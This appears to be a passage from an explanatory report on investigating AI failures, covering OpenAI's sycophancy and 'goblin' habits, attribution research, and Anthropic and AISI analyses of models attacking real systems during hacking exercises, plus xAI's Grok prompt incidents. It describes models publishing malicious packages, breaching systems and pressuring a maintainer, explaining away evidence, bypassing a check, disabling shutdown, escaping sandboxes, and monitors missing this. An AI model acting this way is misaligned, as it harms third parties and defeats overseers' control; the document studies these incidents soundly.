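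The investigation also differs from OpenAI's account of the warnings before launch. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but then a postmortem should examine why it didn't. Four employees also said that A/B testers were more likely to come back to HH daily, while OpenAI had written only that testers liked it.

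The "where we got lucky" field could have recorded that the flattery was so crude that people complained almost at once. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", for example, the chatbot said the idea had potential. The March version flattered users more subtly and stayed in use.

### The goblins as a causal inquiry

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often, but staff weren't especially alarmed.

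With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". To compare Nerdy with everything else, divide each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

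Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This strong correlation doesn't show that training was responsible, because Nerdy's system prompt told the model to use language playfully and acknowledge the strangeness of the world, which might lead any model to mention goblins more often.

OpenAI next audited the rewards. With help from Codex, it compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. So training had been pushing the model toward these words or toward something that usually accompanied them, perhaps playfulness. OpenAI could tell which by replacing "goblin" with a more ordinary word in the stored outputs and scoring them again, but it hasn't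 reported such a test.

The audit didn't explain why a third of the goblin mentions appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since the Nerdy reward applied only under that prompt. OpenAI measured how often the words came up during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

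It also identified a loop that could keep the habit going. The reward makes playful answers more common, and some of them contain creatures. OpenAI then reuses some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, so the model learns the habit again from its own text. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

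GPT-5.5's behavior fits this explanation. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the creatures became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal, filtered creature words out of its training data and added an instruction telling Codex to mention the creatures less. OpenAI hasn't reported training two otherwise identical models, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, which would be the most direct test.

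### Ranking the evidence

These kinds of evidence run from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The behavior is more common after a change, or in one group of conversations | Searching and counting logs |
| Reward audit | Training gave the behavior higher scores than the alternatives | Keeping outputs and their scores, then comparing them |
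| Checkpoint comparison | The behavior appeared or grew during a particular part of training | Keeping copies of the model, then testing each one many times |
| Retraining without the suspected ingredient | The behavior weakens when that ingredient is missing and everything else stays the same | New training runs, several for each version |

Some published explanations include no evidence that readers can check. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature, because some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those for specific historical settings. The model had also become more cautious than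 intended and refused harmless prompts. Both causes are plausible, but the post includes no test, count or example to support them. OpenAI's first statement on GPT-4o was no better supported.

OpenAI's second GPT-4o account gives good evidence that the update as a whole made the model worse, since the complaints followed the release, but it offers only a plausible mechanism for the individual changes. The goblin report has a correlation, a reward audit and measurements taken during training, and lacks only the retraining. OpenAI had an easier job there because a computer can count mentions of goblins, whereas someone has to decide whether the user was right before counting an answer as sycophantic.

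*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, describes a grader that makes this distinction and matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The study applied the grader to three public collections of people's choices between AI models' answers. If users generally reward flattery, the answers they preferred should be more agreeable than the ones they rejected. The preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and 1.5 in a collection that sampled people across five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

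When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, though, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in the five-country collection. Of the three, Chatbot Arena is probably the most like ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, so OpenAI's suspicion of that signal is reasonable. But the results vary so much with who is judging and what they are asked that only an audit of OpenAI's own ratings could confirm that suspicion.

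The study also gives some reason to suspect that memory contributes to sycophancy. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points. OpenAI had written that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Reward audits can also miss small influences. In the 2026 paper *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, researchers scored each answer with two judge models that had different hidden preferences, then separated the part of the reward on which the judges agreed from the part on which they differed. The part on which they differed made up only a few percent of the variation in the reward, but in both settings where the researchers removed it, the trained model no longer picked up the preference. An auditor who found a judge's scores sensible overall could easily overlook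 an influence that small.

### What retraining can reveal

Outsiders can run the stronger tests on models whose makers publish the training data and checkpoints. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied OLMo 3, a small open model, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They asked it factual questions, pushed back on its correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer.

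The model gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning on example answers and 32% of the time after the middle stage of training. The final stage made little difference. The middle stage uses pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. In about half the pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a much smaller model had written the rejected one. The large model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one.

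The researchers then retrained the model on only those pairs, and it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels to make the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the drop is strong evidence that the pairing caused the sycophancy.

Reading the data would not have revealed the cause of the sycophancy. Of roughly 260,000 examples, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. Removing the 60,000 examples that one tracing method identified as most responsible didn't reduce the sycophancy. The researchers estimate that they could have discarded more than 70% of the data without changing the result, because each example contributed a little.

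A filter for creature words can therefore work on goblins, but a similar filter may do nothing about sycophancy. The study covers small models and one narrow kind of sycophancy, so it can't establish what happened inside GPT-4o. But it shows that a lab could train the fault into its model even if a search of the training data finds nothing wrong.

### Tracing behavior to particular examples

Training-data attribution, as *Concept Influence* (2026) defines it, scores each training example by how much a behavior would change if that example counted for more or less in training. The direct method is to leave the example out and retrain the model, but retraining is too expensive to repeat for millions of examples. Most methods therefore estimate the effect from gradients, the adjustments that training on each example would make to the model's internal numbers. This is difficult for large models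 because they have so many of these numbers, so *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses the model's internal representations of the text instead.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examines models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. The researchers found internal features that, when strengthened, made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The experiment shows that the features affect behavior, but testing whether the stories created the features would require training a model without those stories.

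*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution methods on a case with a known answer. Nautiyal gave a small model extra reward for responding to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then used several methods to pick out the rewarded outputs. The methods did more than four times better than chance, but so did ranking outputs by gradient size alone, which ignores the behavior. The methods had mostly detected when the model was changing and couldn't reliably identify which outputs had taught it the response.

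Retraining gave a much clearer result. In a very similar earlier experiment, leaving out the rewarded outputs lowered the rate of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out the same number of random outputs had no effect in any of them.

Even a retraining experiment needs to be repeated. Nautiyal ran the main experiment three times with identical settings, and the finished models gave the planted response to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. If a lab removed a suspected cause from the training, retrained once, and saw a behavior fall from 100% to 40%, the drop might be due to chance alone.

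*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which attribution scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that a person acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim. A company explaining its own failure has a motive to do that, so it should choose its methods before seeing the results and publish any results that disagree. For now, attribution is best used to decide what to leave out of a retraining run.

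### How much retraining would have cost OpenAI

OpenAI named three kinds of change in the GPT-4o update: user feedback, memory and fresher data. Testing every combination of them three times would take 24 training runs. Testing only the full update and a version without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, three times each, would take six. None of these runs would need to repeat pretraining, because each would start from a model that is already pretrained. A lab could also try the comparison on a smaller model first, though the result might not hold for the larger one.

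OpenAI sometimes retrains a model to investigate a mistake. After it discovered in 2026 that it had accidentally given some of its automated graders access to models' written reasoning, it reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The scale of that training is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't work out what another run would cost or judge whether the cost was a good reason not to do one.

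## Explaining why an AI agent took harmful actions

OpenAI could trace the goblins in its models' output by counting words. An agent's harmful action is harder to explain because it may come after hours of work, and the reasons the model writes down along the way can be wrong or have little to do with the action.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and harness. Contextual factors belong to the particular situation, such as the task, the tools and any misleading text the agent came across. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent dealt with that situation, such as misunderstanding a request.

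The most detailed public investigation of this kind by an AI lab is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). It covers the four incidents the company found by searching its old transcripts.

### What the models did

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent tries to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts wrongly ruled out internet access and didn't define which systems the models could attack. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

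| Model | How the exercise went wrong | What the model did to real systems | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials in the exercise gave it access to the real internet | Published a malicious software package, then used credentials leaked by a system that installed it to enter a company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system nearby on the network | It recognized a real company's name |
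| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target | In the most aggressive run, downloaded user data and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token allowance |

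Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Both points would go under "where we got lucky" in Google's template.

### How the diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. If that explanation was complete, closing the network connection would fix most of the problem. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration and promised a deeper analysis.

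By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned, meaning that they did not reliably act as their developer intended. The problems it named were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic said it had mistakenly relied on the models' stated beliefs in July because it was hurrying to disclose the incidents.

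The July explanation was right that the open internet connection contributed to the incidents. Anthropic still thinks that none of them would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. The mistake was to treat the connection as nearly the whole explanation.

### Reading the model's reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic mainly read the model's written reasoning alongside its actions. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning showed that it treated what it saw as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether it was real 27% of the time. It clearly recognized a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. Anthropic then showed the same evidence to other copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

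The comparison isn't quite even. The copies had to answer a direct question about whether the evidence was real, and they hadn't read a prompt that falsely ruled out internet access. Someone who trusted that prompt would reasonably discount a few odd signs. But trust of this kind should wear away. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated, and each new clue was twice as likely to appear on the real internet. After seven independent clues, the odds that the internet was real would be:

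$$\frac{1}{99} \times 2^7 = \frac{128}{99} \approx 1.3$$

By then it would be slightly more likely to be real than not. In practice, clues overlap, so it would take more than seven, but Mythos 5 took over 1,800 actions. The false prompt can explain an early misreading much better than one that lasted almost the whole session.

The usual objection to this method is that models don't write down everything that influences them. Their written reasoning can also mislead a reader. The monitor that missed this incident flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the reasoning, and about 50% when its input included only the prompts, actions and results.

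Anthropic also interrupted copies of the run at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. The rate rose to about 40% after the harness condensed the conversation into a summary for the second time. These swings suggest that the model was not simply weighing the evidence.

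The answers also depended on the expected reader. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers that the question described as private notes. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it usually took the acknowledgment back, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7% of these cases. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

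Follow-up questions can lead a model to an answer, just as they can lead a human witness. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it had permission to attack the real company. When asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a company's live systems, it conceded every time that the permission did not cover them. This is good evidence that the model could work out the right answer when someone raised the issue, but weak evidence that it had known the answer all along.

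### Editing the transcript and running it again

Resampling relies less on the model's own account, because Anthropic could count what the model did after each edit.

In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without the added signs. Under the July explanation, doubts about the simulation should have made the model more careful, but they didn't. Its behavior changed more when Anthropic inserted a line stating flatly that the machine was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

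Another edit reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Mythos 5 never stopped without the reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. Anthropic suspects that this "momentum effect" also contributed to the biased reasoning, since the model had already begun a course of action and kept fitting new evidence to it.

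The method gave different results for the other models. More evidence that the company was real did not change the behavior of Opus 4.7, which had already accepted that it was. A banner forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model accessed the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining access was read-only. A firmer note in the user's turn cut the share to zero. The internal research model abandoned the exercise in every rerun when its instructions let it quit without penalty, at least when the offer came as its target went down.

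Resampling also showed that the research model's decision to stop was lucky. When rerun from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

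These reruns all start from a transcript in which the model has already begun a course of action, so they can't fully explain why it began. Edited evidence may also look unnatural, and in the longer reruns another Claude model had to invent the replies from outside systems.

### Inspecting activations and rebuilding the exercise

Anthropic next looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. One tool turns these numbers into written descriptions. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, 44 (19%) had a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. In a separate set of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, about 4% had descriptions that repeatedly mentioned rationalizing. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text,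 which was a justification for continuing. Anthropic treats these results as weak support and inconclusive on their own, which seems right.

The remaining method was to build new simulated exercises with no permitted solution and run each model through them from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Its reasoning always treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. This time that was correct, so the result isn't evidence of how the model would behave if it recognized a real victim. The automated auditor running the exercises was also trying to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are higher than ordinary exercises would produce.

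Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in all these replications. Its chart of attempts to escape a sandbox (an isolated test environment) supports this less clearly, with Sonnet 4.6 at 70% and Mythos 5 at 59%.

Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most practice interpreting them. But those are the two methods that depend on the model's account of itself. The resampling results deserve at least as much weight, because they compare what the model did under different conditions. Other models graded most of the outputs, and a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient distorts a single percentage more than it distorts a comparison.

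### Searching the training for a cause

Anthropic could not find a single root cause. It scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios and searched old training runs for it. Mild forms appeared in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, for example when the model decided that the tests wouldn't check whether it had followed an instruction. The rate didn't rise during training, so the rewards probably weren't encouraging it directly. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that a website was simulated. Some of those tasks were faulty and had no legitimate solution.

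The most informative finding is that Anthropic released a version of Mythos 5 trained without certain exercises, a decision it now considers a mistake. In these exercises, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting that. Anthropic had trained one version with early exercises of this kind and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy.

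Anthropic later took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a larger set of these exercises:

| Version | Mean biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | about 5.2 |
| Trained onward with more alignment exercises | about 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | about 4.1 |

A comparison from a shared starting point is much better evidence than finding examples in the training data. But it doesn't measure the effect of the original decision, because the new set was broader than the one Anthropic had dropped. The version Anthropic released also differed in having a penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which could plausibly make a model less inclined to ask whether a target is in scope. Nautiyal's small models behaved very differently after identical training, so a lab would want to repeat the training of each version before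 relying much on the exact gap.

Biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation either. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale, yet took severely harmful actions in only 21% of the simulated exercises. Something else, perhaps greater persistence or skill, made Mythos 5's bias more dangerous.

### The AISI incident

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in AISI's hacking test, where it also used fake accounts to press the open-source project's maintainer to accept its malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. AISI had switched on internet access deliberately, whereas the connection in the earlier incident was left open by accident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models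 to avoid the internet.

Early explanations focused on the setup. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled safeguards. AISI accepted that its design choices had enabled the attacks "to some degree", according to The Record, but said it had not expected them to be so severe. It also didn't yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

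AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary the harness had made of the model's earlier work. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. Once the summary contained about four, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task instead, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

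In Anthropic's experiment, a single blunt line was enough to stop the original upload. The difference may be due to timing, since that line came immediately before the action, while AISI put its warnings in a summary and then let the model work for up to 50 turns. That would fit the way the scope reminder's effect faded.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers use such files. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and these arguments always supported the conclusion that let it continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning".

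Another possible explanation is habit. Anthropic points out that many of its training tasks are simulated, so its models may tend to conclude that something is simulated whenever they are unsure. A fixed habit fits poorly with the 79% result, because copies of Mythos 5 usually recognized real evidence when they saw it alone. A better test would use an exercise that the model could finish only by deciding that something was real. If the bad arguments then favored "real", the task would be driving them, but if they still favored "simulated", habit would be the better explanation.

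AISI and Anthropic each ran a broader simulated test on several models:

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's rates are higher than AISI's partly because they include lesser steps, such as faking an identity. In both tests, Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than the other three models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 32% in AISI's test, but that figure is hard to interpret because its output in 89% of runs described the results it was seeing as fabricated. GPT-5.5 scored 0%, but the main reasons in its output for not attacking were practical obstacles, so the score is less reassuring than it looks.

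XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer Claude models did better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. Mythos 5 suspected that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, and newer Claude models suspected this much more often. Anthropic's checkpoint comparison supports the training explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because the extra training exercises and the scoring scenarios both gave models tasks they should not finish. The extra training may therefore have taught the model to recognize such a test. Comparing how often each checkpoint suspected a test would help.

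### Misalignment or mistake

*Model forensics* is a recent name for investigating why a model took a harmful action. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies a harmful act as misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm. The distinction affects the remedy. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands may be enough for a confused model, but a model that intends the harm will look for a way around it.

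The post lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped doing it once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The researchers chose the ten cases to make this point, so the list can't show what share of alarming cases are innocent.

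Their own case study shows how to test a motive. They asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, to make a small change to some software, but a checking program blocked the change until the model had fixed many older errors. In 13% of runs it broke its instructions and bypassed the check. The researchers tried three predictions:

- If the model was avoiding work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix. It did.
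- If it had misunderstood the instructions, it should sometimes advise someone else to leave the errors alone. It never did.
- If it knew that the user would object, it should try to hide the shortcut. Given a choice of how closely a reviewer would look, it was no more likely to choose the narrower review after cheating.

The researchers concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that the third test might have failed for other reasons, such as the model suspecting that it was being tested.

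Opus 4.7 comes closest to making a mistake by this definition, since it appears to have assumed it had permission. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It acknowledged the risk to real systems in most answers when it committed to its plan but in almost none when it carried the plan out. There may be no single answer to whether it knew of the risk, because, as the post notes, a model can represent a belief at one point in its text and not at another, but investigators can still find out what changes the behavior.

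### When "misaligned" ends the inquiry too early

Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes the model's conduct at AISI as severe overreach and dishonesty. A reader could easily stop there, as one might have stopped at "pilot error" after Lion Air flight 610. The framework of Ezell and colleagues encourages an investigator to continue. Its three groups appear below, with the edits that had the most effect in reruns:

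| Incident | System factors | Context | Cognitive error | Effective edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, package upload | Some alignment training dropped | Open connection; prompt denied it | Explained away signs of a real internet | Flat statement that the machine was live, or a scope reminder just before the action |
| Internal research model | No clear way to give up | Target shut down; prompt denied internet access | Took the internet for a replica | A way to quit without penalty |
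| Opus 4.7 | None identified | Real company with a similar name | Assumed that a reachable target was permitted | Notice forbidding access |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Broken command for giving up | Target unreachable | Took outside machines for part of the exercise | Not tested |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Some alignment training dropped | Open internet; no instruction to avoid it | Took a real maintainer for a simulated one | "DO NOT ATTACK" in the summary |

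"Misaligned" could describe every row, so an engineer couldn't learn from it that one model needed a working way to quit and another needed a clear statement of what it was allowed to attack. It is also too broad to explain why these runs went wrong when 34 of Mythos 5's 43 runs at AISI did not.

The opposite error is to leave out the model's conduct. Anthropic came close to this in July, and the NTSB criticized Ethiopia's report on the second 737 MAX crash for a similar omission. AISI (2026) treats alignment as one contributing cause and says that test environments must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. Investigators can reasonably find that a model was misaligned, as long as they also ask what in its training and situation produced the behavior.

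With models, an investigator can actually carry out James Reason's substitution test by putting a comparable model in the same situation. Anthropic gave nine models the transcripts up to just before each harmful step and recorded how often they declined to take it. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time, while most of the others declined between 53% and 100% of the time. Much of that failure was therefore specific to Mythos 5. On the research model's transcript, Opus 4.7 and the newer Opus 5 took the harmful step nearly every time, as the research model did, so replacing it with either would probably not have prevented that incident. The test covers only one turn, and each substitute continues from a history that another model wrote.

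## Writing the account without blaming a person, a supplier or the model

In February 2025, people using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, wrote on X that an employee had added it. In the explanations eWeek quotes, the employee "saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help" and was "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

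The first explanation gives the employee's reason, which an investigator can follow up, for example by asking whether staff often edited the prompt in response to criticism. The second gives the employee's background, which doesn't explain how the line reached users. A reader who accepts it will probably conclude that xAI should hire more carefully.

### Three explanations from xAI

In February, Babuschkin disclosed that the employee had not asked anyone to confirm the change, that code reviewers had missed it, that Musk had not been involved, and that xAI had removed the line once users pointed it out. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes Babuschkin as saying that "the system is working as it should".

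That was only partly true. To its credit, xAI let users read the prompt, which is how they found the line. But the reviewers had missed it, and outsiders noticed it before staff did. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes Babuschkin as wishing the employee had "asked for confirmation before pushing the change". A safeguard that depends on people choosing to ask will fail whenever someone doesn't think to. The only change Babuschkin described was removing the line.

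Less than three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI attributed this to "an unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the review process. VentureBeat objected that xAI had given no names and no technical detail. xAI did not identify the person but still accused them of acting without permission. A blameless report would also leave out the name, but it would explain how someone got around the review.

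The repairs xAI promised in May were better than February's. The company said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so the public could review every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. If xAI had examined access to the prompt in February, it might have added those checks before May.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI apologized and gave a much more technical explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. Late on 7 July, an update to code outside the model had added old instructions to the prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours until xAI switched the bot off. Staff tested the instructions separately and identified three lines as the main causes. One told Grok not to be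 afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI deleted the instructions, rebuilt the system around them and tested it on simulations of the posts that had triggered the behavior. It also said it had added monitoring and checks before release.

This account is the best of the three because it blames no employee and describes an actual experiment, but it still has large gaps. Willison noticed that the offending line about political correctness had never appeared in the prompts xAI published. The public could review those prompts on GitHub, as xAI had promised in May, but they were not the complete prompts that Grok received.

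xAI had also just made a change that it did publish. Fortune (2025) reported that the new prompt told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Willison at first suspected these lines. xAI's explanation blamed the old instructions and didn't discuss the new ones. Running Grok with each set alone and then with both would show whether they had combined to cause the failure. Willison also relays a comment from Ian Bicking, a programmer, that a change of prompt could not push other companies' models into such behavior. If that is right, the model's training contributed too, although xAI described the cause as independent of the underlying model.

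| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Why did the reviewers miss the line? | How did someone get around the review? | Did anyone check what the code change would do to the prompt? |
| Access | Who could approve a change to the live prompt? | Who could edit the live prompt alone? | Why were the old instructions still in the system? |
| Testing | Did any test ask Grok about Musk or Trump? | Did any test run on the edited prompt? | Did the tests use the complete prompt? |

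For a while, xAI kept its promise to publish. On 15 July it described two faults in its new model, Grok 4. The model searched the web when asked for its surname and found jokes about MechaHitler, and it searched for the views of xAI or Musk when asked what it thought. Willison links to the exact edits that xAI made in response. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with releasing its prompts regularly, while Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their main systems. But by September 2026, the company's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed no update to the prompts since 18 November 2025. Perhaps nothing changed in those ten months, but it seems more likely that the company stopped publishing the changes.

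### Rewriting one sentence

Babuschkin's posts in February amount to roughly this:

> A former OpenAI employee who hadn't absorbed our culture changed Grok's prompt without asking.

A writer can remove the blame in five steps and add facts at most of them.

1. **Cut what describes the person and not the event.** "An employee changed Grok's prompt without asking."
2. **Say what the employee did and why.** "An employee had seen negative posts on X and wanted to help. The employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation."
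3. **Compare the missing step with the rules.** "The employee didn't ask anyone to confirm the change. Our rules [did/did not] require this, and our software let the change go live without it."
4. **Add the other people and checks.** "Code reviewers missed the line. Users found it, and we removed it."
5. **List what is still unknown.** "We are finding out what the reviewers saw, and whether any of our tests ask Grok about Musk."

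The brackets in the third step matter most, because the original sentence implies that the employee broke a rule but doesn't establish that there was one. The final version leaves out only the employee's previous job and supposed attitude. If the person was new and nobody had explained how prompt changes work, the report should include that, because xAI can fix it.

A writer can also take blamelessness too far. "A line was added to the prompt" blames nobody, but it leaves out the employee's reason for adding it, which is a useful clue. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* describes teams that never reach the cause because they refuse to discuss what a colleague did in a review that is supposed to be blameless.

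### Blaming suppliers, users and the model

*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) names Irregular as the outside company that helped run Anthropic's hacking tests. Tarre (2026) writes in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that a "misunderstanding" between the two companies left the internet connection open. In August, Anthropic described the problem as "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". Both descriptions may be accurate, but the first involves both companies, while the second puts the fault inside the supplier's system.

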